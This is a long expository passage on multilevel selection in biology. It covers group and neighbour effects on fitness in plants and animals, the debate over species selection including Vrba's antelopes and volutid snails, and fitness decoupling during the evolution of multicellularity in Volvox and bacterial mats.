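Stevens, Goodnight and Kalisz published the first contextual analysis of a natural population in 1995. They studied the wildflower *Impatiens capensis*, or jewelweed, in a continuous stand with no obvious groups. They tried neighbourhoods of different sizes and found that plants more than 0.25 metres apart had little effect on one another. They measured fitness by survival, the number of open flowers, and the number of closed flowers, which fertilise themselves.

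Larger plants did better on all three measures. Goodnight reports that the size of a plant's neighbours did not significantly affect its number of open flowers, but that plants with large neighbours had fewer closed flowers. He describes the group effect on survival as a nonsignificant trend, while Marín, Clark and colleagues list survival as subject to group selection in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*.

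For closed flowers, a plant's own size and its neighbours' size had about equal and opposite effects, which is the pattern of soft selection. The study's clearest group effect is therefore an example of the disputed case. If the plants had grown in separate groups, Price's between-group term would have been close to zero.

Studies of wild stands can also mistake the effect of soil for an effect of neighbours. Plants in rich soil may all be large and leave many seeds, so that the size of a plant's neighbours predicts its fitness even if they don't affect it. Experiments can reduce this problem. For *The Influence of Neighbor Relatedness on Multilevel Selection*, Donohue (2003) planted clumps of 20 sea rocket seedlings on a beach in Indiana. In each clump, four seedlings competed with 16 others that were their siblings, members of one other family, or a mixture. She measured fitness by counting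 segments of fruit, most of which contain a single seed. She found group selection on size only among siblings, which did better if their neighbours were heavier but shorter. One reason may be that clumps of siblings differed more from one another than the other clumps did.

Donohue (2004), in *Density-Dependent Multilevel Selection in the Great Lakes Sea Rocket*, compared plants growing alone with groups of eight and groups of 20. The isolated plants served as a control because they were too far apart to interact, so any group effect among them would have been spurious. She found none. Group selection was strongest in the groups of eight, where it opposed individual selection, although she had expected it to be strongest in the densest groups. In the groups of 20, neighbours affected plants in the middle differently from those at the edge, and there was no group selection overall.

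As Goodnight points out, the trait may not be heritable, so a regression on one generation does not show whether the next will be different. Breeding experiments can test this directly. Hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes fatally. In an experiment published in 1996, William Muir bred from the most productive cages. Marín and colleagues report that deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among hens housed alone. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. This is strong evidence that selection on groups can change a population quickly, but a breeder chose the groups, so we can learn little from it about how often this happens in the wild.

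*Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* (Philson, Martin and Blumstein, 2025) reports a 19-year study of wild yellow-bellied marmots in Colorado. The researchers recorded friendly interactions, such as grooming and play, among 723 animals in 172 groups. They paired individual traits with group traits, for example a marmot's number of social partners with the proportion of possible partnerships in its group that existed.

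Selection on group structure was at least as strong as selection on individual behaviour. Adult female marmots with fewer partners reproduced more successfully, and adult females in groups that were harder to split up were more likely to survive hibernation. However, these effects appeared only for certain measures of fitness and certain ages and sexes. With eight traits and four measures of fitness, some of the effects could be due to chance.

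### How much evidence there is

In a review on the preprint server EcoEvoRxiv, Marín and colleagues try to correct what they see as a misconception that multilevel selection lacks evidence. They searched 2,950 articles and, with some additions from a second search, found 280 studies that they count as support, 100 in the field and 180 in the laboratory.

The total is less impressive than it sounds, because by "support" the reviewers mean only that a study explicitly measured selection at more than one level. A study could count even if the group didn't matter. The reviewers also left out 166 articles that described group selection as only possible or plausible, and they expect that many negative results were never published. Their definition of multilevel selection covers both MLS1 and MLS2, and their list includes 19 psychology experiments and many studies of how animals' genes affect their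 companions.

The 25 field studies that used contextual analysis bear most directly on MLS1. Marín and colleagues could extract coefficients from 19 of them. Group and individual selection acted in the same direction in some studies and in opposite directions in others. The reviewers describe the two as comparable in strength overall, but name ten studies in which individual selection was stronger. This is good evidence that an organism's group often affects its fitness, at least in the populations that biologists have chosen to study. It is weaker evidence that group selection has shaped many traits, because contextual analysis covers only one generation at a time.

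### Groups or neighbours

The jewelweed study raises the question of whether MLS1 needs groups. In *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, Godfrey-Smith (2006) compares two populations. In one, organisms live in separate groups of five, and each affects the fitness of the other four. In the other, each organism occupies a square on a grid and affects the fitness of the four whose squares share an edge with its own. Altruism can evolve in both populations if altruists tend to interact with other altruists.

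Only the first population divides naturally into groups. If A affects B and B affects C there, A also affects C, because all three belong to the same group of five. On the grid, A may affect B and B may affect C even though A and C are too far apart to interact. Grouping everyone connected by a chain of neighbours would put the whole population in one group, with no other group to compete with. Alternatively, each organism could be the centre of its own cross-shaped group of five, but then every organism would belong to five groups and its offspring would be counted five times. Three of the four neighbours that affect each outer member of a cross would also be outside it.

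Godfrey-Smith concludes that multilevel selection requires a population that divides at least approximately into groups, so he treats an organism's neighbours on the grid as part of its environment. Price's equation also requires such a division, with every organism in exactly one group. Contextual analysis requires only a value of Z for each organism, which can be an average over its neighbours. Goodnight therefore sees no mathematical difference between separate groups and overlapping neighbourhoods.

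The coefficient b₂ measures the same kind of effect in discrete groups and in continuous populations, and anyone who wants to predict whether a trait will spread needs to know it. But "multilevel" implies a higher level, and a continuous stand of jewelweed contains no collectives. Damuth and Heisler also defined MLS1 in terms of group membership. Donohue's clumps and Muir's cages meet that definition, while the jewelweed shows only that neighbours affect one another's fitness.

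### Ellis's proposal to divide MLS1

In *Multi-Level Selection in Biology*, Ellis (2013) proposes splitting MLS1 according to why a trait helps the individual. MLS1E favours traits that would help even without a group, such as a buffalo's speed or strength. MLS1G favours traits that help only because the group exists, such as a tendency to stay with a herd that can fight off lions together, or to learn from older animals where to find water.

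Ellis accepts that MLS1E is not multilevel selection as far as the individuals are concerned. Faster buffalo do better in any herd, so a herd of fast buffalo does better as a cross-level byproduct of its members' speed. The regression used in contextual analysis already separates this byproduct from the effect of the group. Calling the byproduct a kind of MLS1 brings back the confusion that the regression was meant to remove.

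MLS1G adds something more useful. The ordinary regression assumes that every member gains equally from its group, but a sociable buffalo may gain more from a herd than one that wanders off. Ellis therefore multiplies the individual's trait by the group's:

w = β₁zE + β₂zGZG + e

Here zE is a trait that helps anywhere, such as speed, zG is how sociable the individual is, ZG is a trait of the herd, such as defending its members together, and e is the error. If either zG or ZG is zero, the herd doesn't affect the individual's fitness. Researchers could add the product of zG and ZG to an ordinary contextual analysis without dividing MLS1 in two, but they would also need to keep a separate term for the group's trait. Without that term, an individual that contributes nothing to its group also gains nothing from it, whereas the selfish members in the altruism example gain as much from the altruists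 as the altruists themselves do. Ellis's equation on its own therefore leaves out the free-riding that makes altruism hard to explain.

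## Species that leave daughter species

MLS2 requires collectives with identifiable parents and offspring, and species meet this requirement better than most groups do. A new species usually splits off from a single parent species, and the two don't mix again the way the newts did, because they rarely interbreed. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, add that species have a distinct beginning and end, stay much the same in between, and resemble their parent species more than they resemble other species of the parent's generation. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, accordingly describes macroevolution, or evolution above the species level, as mainly MLS2.

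### Speciation, extinction and fitness

A species can succeed by producing many daughter species or by lasting a long time. The speciation rate, λ, is the average number of daughter species that a species produces per million years. The extinction rate, μ, is the average number of extinctions per species per million years. If both rates stay constant, a group that starts as one species has an average of e^((λ − μ)t) living species after *t* million years.

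Suppose that some species in a group are specialists, which live in one kind of habitat, and others are generalists, which live in many. The rates in this example are invented.

| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Speciation rate (λ) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Extinction rate (μ) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Average lifetime of a species (1 / μ) | 3.3 million years | 20 million years |
| Daughter species per lifetime (λ / μ) | 1.7 | 2 |
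| Average number of species after 10 million years, starting from one | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Chance that the whole line has died out by then | 56% | 28% |

A generalist species leaves more daughters over its lifetime, but specialists multiply faster because their daughters arrive sooner and soon have daughters of their own. Collective fitness 2 must therefore be measured over a fixed period when collectives differ in how long they live. Specialists also face more risk. More than half of their lines die out within ten million years, while the surviving lines contain about 17 species each, which gives an average of 7.4 across all lines.

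None of these figures depends on how many individuals a species has. A species whose population doubles is still one species. If a new mountain range splits a population and the halves become separate species, one species has become two, even though no animal has left more young than before. The number of individuals can matter indirectly, since Jablonski reports that species that live over a wide area tend to survive longer. But if animals move and breed across the whole area, this may keep populations from diverging into new species.

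### Vrba's antelopes

Stanley called any systematic difference in speciation or extinction "species selection". In 1980 the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba objected that this definition did not distinguish the pattern from its cause. She and Gould later used the word "sorting" for the pattern, in which some units leave more successors than others, whether because of selection, chance or something else.

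Vrba's effect hypothesis is that much sorting among species is a side effect of selection among organisms, and so a kind of cross-level byproduct. Selection favours a trait because it helps the organisms that have it. The trait also happens to make their species more likely to split or die out, so species with the trait become more or less common.

Her main example was a pair of African antelope groups. One, the Alcelaphini, contains the hartebeests, wildebeests and blesbok. The other, the Aepycerotini, contains the impala. In *Evolutionary Pattern and Process in the Sister-Group Alcelaphini-Aepycerotini* (1984), Vrba chose them because they are sister groups, meaning that each is the other's closest relative, and because both have living species and a fossil record. Any difference between them must have arisen since they separated. (Later DNA evidence left the impala's exact place in the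 family tree uncertain.)

The Alcelaphini have produced far more species than the impalas, but three-quarters of the species that Vrba (1979) classified in *Phylogenetic analysis and classification of fossil and recent Alcelaphini Mammalia* are extinct. Lieberman and Vrba (1995), in *Hierarchy Theory, Selection, and Sorting*, attribute the difference between the two groups to how they use resources, since alcelaphines are specialists and impalas are generalists. When a changing climate shrinks a habitat to scattered patches, specialists can become stranded in them, and the stranded populations may evolve into new species or die out. Generalists can live in the land between the patches, so their populations stay in contact.

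Vrba (1987), in *Ecology in relation to speciation rates*, tested this explanation on several groups of African mammals. The alternatives were that speciation depends on birth rates, gene flow between populations, outside events or chance. She compared the groups' life histories, population structure, mobility and habitat choice, and the results agreed best with the explanation based on resource use.

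There are many more alcelaphine species than impala species, but Lieberman and Vrba report that the two groups contain roughly equal numbers of animals. A biologist who counted only animals would therefore see little difference between the two groups. Lieberman and Vrba conclude that the division of life into species affects evolution even without species selection.

### Damuth and Heisler's reply

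Damuth and Heisler argued that the effect hypothesis needs two conditions, which are stricter than they may seem.

The first condition is that belonging to one species rather than another has no effect of its own on an organism's fitness. This means that there is no MLS1 among species, and the coefficient b₂ in a contextual analysis is zero. For example, a wildebeest with a given diet and body size would have to leave as many calves in one species as in another. The condition fails if it leaves fewer where all its neighbours eat the same grass.

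The second condition is that the fitness of organisms directly determines the fitness of their species. As with groups A and B, this would be true if all species had the same population size. But a species may split because a desert has spread across its range, regardless of how many young its members have.

Fossils cannot show whether either condition holds, because they don't record how many offspring an animal left. A palaeontologist would have to compare that number for similar animals in different species to check the first condition, and compare each species' average number of offspring with its number of daughter species to check the second. They could therefore find that specialist species split more often than generalist ones without knowing whether the effect hypothesis, as Damuth and Heisler defined it, was true.

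They also thought the conditions would rarely hold in nature. This is plausible, because crowding or a shared disease is enough to violate the first condition, and almost any accident of geography can violate the second.

Their reply is convincing against the hypothesis they describe, but Vrba herself seems to claim less. Lieberman and Vrba wrote in 2005 that an effect occurs when differences in the *traits* of organisms explain differences in speciation and extinction. The antelopes can meet this condition without meeting Damuth and Heisler's second one. A specialised diet may cause a species to split more often even if specialists don't leave more young than generalists, and the similar numbers of animals in the two groups suggest that the specialists may not have left more.

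Damuth and Heisler showed that the fitness of a species is usually not just another name for the fitness of its members. Vrba could accept this. She and Lieberman wrote in 2005 that even effects involve a fitness that arises at the level of the species, because the species' closed gene pool turns what happens to organisms into speciation or extinction. The remaining dispute was whether to call the process species selection when the trait responsible belongs to organisms.

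### Whose trait it has to be

Biologists divide the traits of species into aggregate and emergent characters. An aggregate character is a simple statistic of the members' traits, such as their average height. An emergent character depends on how the members are organised, such as whether a species forms one continuous population or many isolated ones.

Vrba held that selection at any level must act on characters that are emergent at that level. Lieberman and Vrba give the example of a leopard, whose genes and cells produce its spots, though only the whole leopard is spotted. Similarly, the behaviour of organisms may divide a species into isolated populations, but no organism has a population structure. They argue that without this requirement, species selection would no longer be analogous to Darwin's natural selection.

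Damuth and Heisler's equations, which Lloyd and Gould (1993) reproduce in *Species selection on variability*, show why MLS2 needs no emergent character. Suppose that groups start at the same size, and let Z be the average trait of a group's members and ΔZ the change in that average due to selection inside the group. The total effects of selection on the average among organisms and the average among groups are then

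organisms: E(ΔZ) + Cov(ω, ΔZ) + Cov(ω, Z)

groups: E(ΔZ) + Cov(Ω, ΔZ) + Cov(Ω, Z)

Here ω and Ω are a group's collective fitness 1 and collective fitness 2, each divided by the average for all groups. The two lines differ only in which of these they use to measure a group's success. In both, the first term is the average change inside groups. The second is positive if selection tends to raise the trait more in more successful groups. The third is positive if groups that already had a high average are more successful.

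In the earlier example of red group A and blue group B, nothing changed inside the groups, so only the third term remains, and it is positive for organisms and negative for groups. Yet Z is only an aggregate character, the share of members that are red. If an aggregate character varies with the number of daughter groups, the mix of groups will change, whether or not any group has an emergent character.

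Lloyd, a philosopher, and Gould took the same side. They argued that a species' fitness has to arise at the species level, but that the trait can be aggregate or emergent. In their view, biologists had confused selection with adaptation. Emergent characters matter in the search for features that evolved because they helped the species, but selection among species can change which species exist without building any such feature. According to Lieberman and Vrba, Gould had restricted species selection to emergent characters in the mid-1980s but was wavering by 1990.

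Lloyd and Gould's favourite example was genetic variability, which the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky had described in 1937 as a hedge against extinction. A species whose members are all closely adapted to present conditions does well for now, but if conditions change, a more varied species is more likely to include members that can cope. Lloyd and Gould treated variability as an aggregate character that the stricter definition would exclude. The disagreement is fairly narrow, however, because Vrba had already listed patterns of variation in a gene pool among the emergent characters in 1989, provided that daughter species could inherit them. Lieberman and Vrba reply that Lloyd and Gould had misread her.

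| What makes some species split more or last longer | Vrba | Lloyd and Gould |
|---|---|---|
| Traits of organisms, such as diet | Effect of selection on organisms | Species selection |
| Genetic variability | Species selection, if heritable | Species selection |
| Geographic range or population structure | Species selection | Species selection |

The inclusive definition fits MLS2 better, because MLS2 concerns differences in the success of collectives, whatever causes them. But the method that Lloyd and Gould recommend for detecting species selection is close to a test for MLS1. They would first describe selection among organisms and move up a level only if something about the species leaves an unexplained difference in the organisms' fitness. A biologist who followed this method strictly could miss a species that splits often without any change in how many young its members leave.

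Vrba's distinction is still useful for locating the trait responsible, and Jablonski offers a practical way to draw it. He counts a character as emergent if its consequences are the same however lower levels produce it. In a 1959 experiment, researchers bred fruit flies for larger wings, which came from larger cells in some cases and from more cells in others. The breeding favoured large wings either way, so wing size is a trait of the fly, not of its cells. By the same reasoning, geographic range is a trait of the species if a wide range protects against extinction whether it results from drifting larvae or from a broad diet.

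### Volutid snails

In some species of volutids, a family of sea snails, the larvae drift and feed in the plankton, which carries genes between distant populations. In others, the young develop without this stage and usually settle near their parents, so populations easily become isolated. These species tended to be specialists. They split and went extinct more often than the species with drifting larvae, but eventually they were the only ones left.

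In 1982 Gould presented the volutids as a case of species selection. The obvious objection is that how a larva feeds is a trait of an organism, so selection on organisms could have produced the non-drifting young. The extra species would then be a side effect, as with the antelopes.

Lloyd and Gould answered with an explanation based on variability. Isolated populations become separate species, each with its own way of making a living, and together these species hold more genetic variety than a few widespread ones would. Most of them die out, but a line that keeps producing new species is likely to have some that succeed when the environment changes. On this view, the line split often because of its larvae but survived because of its variety. Lloyd and Gould presented this only as one possible account that biologists could test.

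The account has two weaknesses. The variety belongs to a whole line of related species, so the unit that benefits from it is no longer a single species. And since splitting produces the variety, it is hard to tell whether the line survived because its species were varied or because there were many of them. As a rough measure of success, Lloyd and Gould borrow a definition of fitness as the probability of still having descendants after, say, 100 million years. With the invented rates in the earlier table, that probability would be about 50% for generalists and 40% for specialists, although specialists would have far more species on average. Frequent splitting is therefore not always an advantage by this measure.

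They also faced an older objection from the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who accepted that species selection was possible but thought it too weak to matter. He argued that organisms are born so much more often than species that selection among organisms should overwhelm selection among species. Lloyd and Gould replied that this advantage counts for little if most species barely change once they have formed, as the theory of punctuated equilibria holds. *The case for species selection* emphasises that extinction also cuts short any change under way within a species. Jablonski concedes that selection among species is probably too slow to build a wing, but it may still determine how many species have wings.

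### Evidence from family trees

Counting organisms or species is not enough to show whether a trait raises speciation or lowers extinction. Among turritellids, another family of sea snails, species without drifting larvae outnumber those with them by two or three to one, and some palaeontologists attributed this to species selection. In 1993, Lieberman and two colleagues used DNA to reconstruct part of the family tree. Drifting larvae appeared to be the original condition, and they had been lost at least twice, with little sign of change in the opposite direction.

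A one-way change of this kind can make non-drifting species the majority even if both kinds split and die out at the same rates. In Price's equation, it belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. Lieberman and Vrba conclude that species selection must have played a minor role. This goes a little too far, since selection may have contributed even if one-way change alone could have produced the majority. As they say themselves, finding out would require comparing the two kinds' rates of diversification (speciation minus extinction).

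Biologists now estimate such rates with statistical models. They take a dated family tree of living species, record which ones have a certain trait, and look for the rates of speciation, extinction and change in the trait that best account for the tree. Emma Goldberg and colleagues used this approach in 2010 on the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and potatoes. Many nightshades are self-incompatible, meaning they reject their own pollen. Others have lost this ability and can fertilise themselves. Goldberg's team found that self-incompatible lineages diversify faster.

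Nightshades have repeatedly lost self-incompatibility, and there is strong evidence that they have not regained it. The share of self-incompatible species should therefore fall over time unless they diversify faster than self-compatible ones. Jablonski lists self-fertilisation among the possible conflicts between levels, in which selection within a species favours a trait that makes the species more likely to go extinct.

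The simplest of these models, however, has a serious flaw. If one branch of a tree diversified quickly for an unrelated reason, such as reaching a new continent, and its species happen to share the trait, the trait may appear to have caused the difference. Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*, therefore fitted 29 models to a tree with data on 651 nightshade species. Some included a "hidden" trait, which stands for any unmeasured factor that might affect diversification.

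Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues also examined whether a plant has two sets of chromosomes or more. Extra sets directly disable self-incompatibility in nightshades, so a study of either trait alone could pick up the effect of the other. When they looked only at chromosomes, they compared the simple model with one in which a hidden trait influenced diversification and chromosome number did not. The data were about 10²⁶ times more probable under the hidden-trait model. Overall, they found that self-incompatibility and an unobserved factor explained diversification better than chromosome number did.

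The earlier result for self-incompatibility therefore held up under a much stricter test, while the one for chromosome number looks like the kind of false result that the simple model can produce. But the hidden trait could be almost anything, including a trait of organisms or species, or a feature of the places where they grow. The study is good evidence of a link between self-incompatibility and the success of species, though it can't establish that one causes the other.

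Trees of living species also leave out extinct ones, so biologists have to infer extinction from the pattern of surviving branches. Such a tree would omit three-quarters of the antelope species that Vrba classified in 1979. Fossils provide more direct evidence. Jablonski cites work on clams and their relatives along the two coasts of North America, where a species' geographic range in the Pliocene, which ended about 2.6 million years ago, helped to predict whether it survived. Palaeontologists can estimate range by mapping where they find shells, but they would be unlikely to learn from a fossil nightshade whether the plant rejected its own pollen.

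## From groups of cells to organisms

An antelope is a group of cells, but its distant ancestors were single cells that reproduced alone. At some point, groups of such cells became organisms. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which a new kind of individual evolves from units that once reproduced alone.

Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, went through such a transition. They can now multiply only inside cells, but Clarke (2014) notes in *Origins of evolutionary transitions* that their ancestors could multiply on their own. She also cites an estimate that multicellular life has evolved from single cells at least 25 times.

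Okasha argued in a 2005 paper, *Multilevel Selection and the Major Transitions in Evolution*, that research on these transitions had changed the question about levels of selection. The older question was which of the existing levels selection acts at. Lewontin could go through molecules, cells, organisms and species one by one because they all already existed. The new question is how several levels came to exist, and selection among organisms cannot explain how the first organisms arose.

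Damuth and Heisler had presented MLS1 and MLS2 as two approaches for a researcher to choose between. Okasha used them to describe the early and late stages of a transition.

### Okasha's three stages

In his 2006 book, Okasha divided a transition into three stages, which Bourrat (2015) summarises in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*.

In the first stage, cells begin to form groups and cooperate. A group's fitness is the average fitness of its cells (collective fitness 1), so selection is MLS1. Cells that gather to feed and then scatter, like the animals in Wilson's trait-groups, would be at this stage.

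In the second stage, groups have daughter groups that a biologist can count. A group's fitness is no longer defined by the fitness of its cells, but the two are still proportional, as they were for groups A and B when every group had ten members. Okasha calls this a grey area between MLS1 and MLS2.

In the third stage, a group's fitness is neither equal nor proportional to the average fitness of its cells. Suppose two kinds of colony each grow from a single cell. A colony of the first kind grows to 100 cells, of which 10 start new colonies and 90 die. A colony of the second kind grows to 60 cells, of which 20 start new colonies. The first kind produces more cells but the second produces more colonies, so selection among colonies is MLS2.

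Fitness decoupling is the claim that, during a transition, a collective's fitness stops being proportional to its members' average fitness. Okasha took this idea from the biologist Richard Michod, who used models to try to explain why a population would go through such a change.

The stages don't fit easily with Damuth and Heisler's view that both kinds are aspects of any case of multilevel selection, since a population can't move from one aspect to the other. They make more sense as a history of what a biologist could usefully count. At first only cells have clear parents and offspring. Later groups do too, and eventually counting groups gives a different answer from counting cells.

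### Michod's model of a germ line

In *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, Michod reviews a model that he and Denis Roze published in 1997. Each group grows from a propagule, here a single cell that an earlier group released. Each cell carries one of two versions of a gene, which makes it either cooperate or defect. Cooperating cells help the group produce more propagules, but they divide more slowly than defecting cells. At each division, a cooperating cell has a small chance of mutating into a defecting one. The model doesn't include mutations in the other direction.

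Defecting cells therefore become more common inside every mixed group, while groups with more cooperating cells produce more propagules. The two effects eventually balance, with cooperating cells at a low frequency. Michod calls the groups at this point proto-organisms.

A second gene can then change how the group develops. In one version of the model, this gene creates a germ line, a separate set of cells that produces all the propagules. The germ line divides for only five units of time, while the rest of the body divides for 40.

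In Michod's example, the mutation rate is 0.003 and defecting cells divide 1.1 times as fast as cooperating ones. If a cooperating cell divides once per unit of time, its line of descent has about an 11% chance of mutating in 40 units but only a 1.5% chance in five. Defecting cells also have less time to take over in five units. In 40 units, a defecting line that was there from the start would divide 44 times and a cooperating line 40 times, so the defecting line would have 2⁴ = 16 times as many cells. After five units, it would have only about 1.4 times as many.

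Propagules from a germ line are therefore much more likely to be cooperating cells. The gene for the germ line spreads along with them, even though it has a disadvantage. Within 60 generations, the frequency of cooperation rises from almost zero to more than 90%. The heritability of group fitness, which measures how closely the fitness of daughter groups follows that of their parent groups, rises from about 0.6 to nearly 1. Michod calls the resulting groups organisms and the change a transition from MLS1 to MLS2.

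The model also works with other changes in development, such as cells that police one another or a fixed group size. It is hypothetical, and Michod acknowledges that a real germ line would need many steps instead of one gene. But it shows that selection on cells and groups can favour a trait that weakens selection among cells.

### From *Chlamydomonas* to *Volvox*

Michod's favourite real example is the volvocine green algae. *Chlamydomonas* lives as a single cell. Its relative *Volvox carteri* is multicellular, with somatic cells that keep it afloat and germ cells that produce the next generation. Biologists compare the two because the ancestor of *Volvox* was probably also a single cell. Clarke points out, however, that *Volvox* did not evolve from *Chlamydomonas*, just as humans did not evolve from chimpanzees.

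These algae swim with whip-like flagella, which interfere with a cell's ability to reproduce. A cell that keeps its flagella longer helps its group swim but delays its own reproduction, so it behaves altruistically. Michod suggests that this conflict between survival and reproduction led to the division of labour in *Volvox*.

Some living species are in between. *Pleodorina starrii* has small somatic cells, but its reproductive cells also swim. *Eudorina elegans* seemed to have no division of labour, but Davison, Nedelcu and colleagues (2025) found that it can develop soma-like cells after a cold shock. In *Plasticity and the evolution of group-level regulation of cellular differentiation*, they propose that the ancestors of species with permanent somatic cells first produced such cells only under stress. The *Eudorina* finding makes this plausible, but evidence from a living species can't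 show that the ancestors of *Volvox* took the same route.

Michod's calculation of fitness shows what a group of cells could gain from dividing the work of survival and reproduction. A cell's fitness is its contribution to survival, *v*, times its contribution to reproduction, *b*. The group's fitness is the total *v* of all its cells times their total *b*.

| | Two unspecialised cells | One somatic cell and one germ cell |
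|---|---|---|
| Contributions to survival (*v*) | 0.3 and 0.3 | 1 and 0 |
| Contributions to reproduction (*b*) | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 and 1 |
| Fitness of each cell | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0 and 0 |
| Fitness of the group | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Specialisation raises the group's fitness and reduces each cell's fitness to zero. The group's gain depends on the shape of the trade-off. If an unspecialised cell could score 0.5 on both tasks, a group of two such cells would also have a fitness of 1 and would gain nothing from specialising. Biologists call a trade-off convex when a cell that does both tasks does each less than half as well as a specialist.

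Such trade-offs can evolve quickly. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* describes an experiment on ten lines of the alga *Chlamydomonas* that lived with rotifers, tiny animals that eat the algae. After 500 generations, the algae had evolved heritable growth in groups, with a convex trade-off between survival and reproduction.

Bourrat objects to the zeros in Michod's calculation. Somatic cells survive and divide while the body grows, and germ cells could not reproduce if they were dead. He thinks Michod and Okasha confused a cell's contribution to the group's survival or reproduction with the cell's own. A baby may die without its mother's milk, but a baby who gets milk doesn't have a fitness of zero.

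Michod now defines decoupling in terms of counterfactual fitness, the fitness a cell would have if it left the group. The zeros make sense on this definition, because a somatic cell of *Volvox* would have no descendants on its own. But Damuth and Heisler's definitions refer to the number of offspring a cell leaves in the group, not to its counterfactual fitness.

### An experiment with bacterial mats

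In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) looked for fitness decoupling in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. When it grows in unshaken broth, mutants appear that produce a glue. The glue holds their cells together in a mat on the surface, where there is more oxygen. Further mutants then appear that live in the mat without making glue. Biologists call these cells cheats. Because making glue slows a cell's growth, the cheats multiply until the mat falls apart.

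Rainey and Kerr (2010) suggested that cheats could also help a mat reproduce. A mat cannot produce another mat, but a cheat could act as a primitive germ cell if its descendants regained the ability to produce glue.

To test this idea, the researchers compared two life cycles. Both began with a single glue-producing cell, which had six days to form a mat. In the first, the researchers transferred only cheats to fresh broth, where the cheats had three days to give rise to new glue-producing cells, one of which founded the next mat. In the second, the researchers removed the cheats and transferred only glue-producing cells.

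A line died out if its mat collapsed or if it failed to produce the type of cell needed for the next step. In a trial of the first life cycle, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth generation. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore divided the 120 lines in each life cycle into 15 populations of eight and replaced any line that died out with a randomly chosen surviving line from the same population. With cheats as germ cells, about five of the eight lines were replaced in each generation.

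After ten generations, the researchers took one representative from each population and compared it with ancestral strains. They measured a line's fitness by competing it against a marked strain for one life cycle and calculating the share of new mats it founded. They measured the fitness of its cells by counting all the cells in a mat at the end of the first six days.

| | Cheats found new mats | Glue-producing cells found new mats |
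|---|---|---|
| Fitness of lines | Rose (p = 0.039) | Rose (p < 0.0001) |
| Fitness of cells | Fell (p = 0.003) | Rose (p = 0.036) |

When glue-producing cells founded the new mats, the improvement in the cells was enough to explain the improvement in the lines, which was therefore a cross-level byproduct. When cheats founded them, the lines became more successful even though their mats contained fewer cells. Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the fitness of lines had become decoupled from the fitness of cells.

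The lines in the first life cycle had become better at switching between the two types of cell, producing the next type earlier and more reliably, although the cheats did not grow any faster. In the most successful line, a mutation had raised the mutation rate and made it easy to gain or lose one letter in a repetitive stretch of DNA. Cells produced glue with seven copies of the letter G in this stretch, but not with eight. When the researchers reversed the mutation that had raised the mutation rate, the line switched more slowly and less reliably.

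The rise in line fitness is only modestly significant, but the genetic switch makes it much more credible and is good evidence that selection among lines can produce a simple form of development. The drop in cell fitness is harder to interpret, because the number of cells in a mat roughly measures its size, and a small animal's cells are not less fit than a large animal's just because there are fewer of them.

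### Fitness over different periods

In 2015 Bourrat argued that claims of fitness decoupling compare fitness over different periods, and therefore in different environments. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues applied this objection to the bacterial mats in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022). The co-authors include Hammerschmidt, Rose and Paul Rainey, who had all worked on the experiment.

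The fitness of lines covered a full nine-day life cycle, including the founding of new mats, while the fitness of cells covered only the six days inside a mat. Bourrat and colleagues say that a valid comparison would count both cells and mats over several life cycles, which was practically impossible.

The two kinds of colony from Okasha's third stage show why this matters.

| | First kind | Second kind |
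|---|---|---|
| Cells in a full-grown colony | 100 | 60 |
| New colonies it founds | 10 | 20 |
| Cells in full-grown colonies after one more generation | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Cells after two more generations | 10,000 | 24,000 |

The first kind has fitter cells only if we stop counting when the first colony is fully grown. After that, its cells multiply tenfold each generation and the second kind's twentyfold, as do the colonies. Bourrat and colleagues prove that cells and collectives have the same long-term growth rate whenever the mix of collective sizes becomes stable.

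They distinguish three ways to measure a cell's fitness. The first is to count cells inside one collective, which can show, for example, whether a cancer will take over a body. The second is to estimate how a cell would do alone. This is Michod's counterfactual fitness, and it may help us learn about the single-celled ancestor. The third is to count cells over the whole life cycle. Only this measure is comparable with the fitness of collectives, and the two cannot decouple.

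Michod's definition avoids this objection because it doesn't compare two counts of actual descendants. He concedes that describing a "transfer" of fitness from cells to groups may wrongly suggest that the total amount of fitness is fixed. But he thinks the word is somewhat justified when altruism evolves, since altruism lowers the cell's fitness and raises the group's.

Bourrat and colleagues accept that counterfactual fitness is useful for finding trade-offs, but they deny that it explains the transition. Their example is yeast that grows in snowflake-shaped clusters. Round cells do best alone, whereas elongated cells pack better into a cluster. Elongated cells therefore evolve in clusters, and the cells' counterfactual fitness falls. But elongated cells would have evolved even if they had also been better at living alone.

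This objection seems right. A loss of counterfactual fitness can show that cells have come to depend on their group, but not why. The objection doesn't affect most of the 2014 results. Lines did evolve to switch more reliably, and only when cheats founded the new mats. But it does rule out the conclusion that the cells' fitness fell while the lines' fitness rose, because over whole life cycles the more successful lines would also leave more cells.

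### Broken trade-offs

Bourrat and colleagues propose studying traits instead of comparing fitness between levels. In their model, cells divide their effort between the collective's growth and its survival. A cell living alone does best by putting all its effort into growth, but a cell in a collective does best by putting some into survival. As cells adapt to life in the collective, they therefore become worse at living alone, which looks like fitness decoupling.

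This continues until the population reaches the best available compromise between the two traits. Most mutations in the model improve one trait at the expense of the other, but a few improve both, which breaks the trade-off and allows further progress. Bourrat and colleagues think that biologists could use such events as a sign that a transition is under way.

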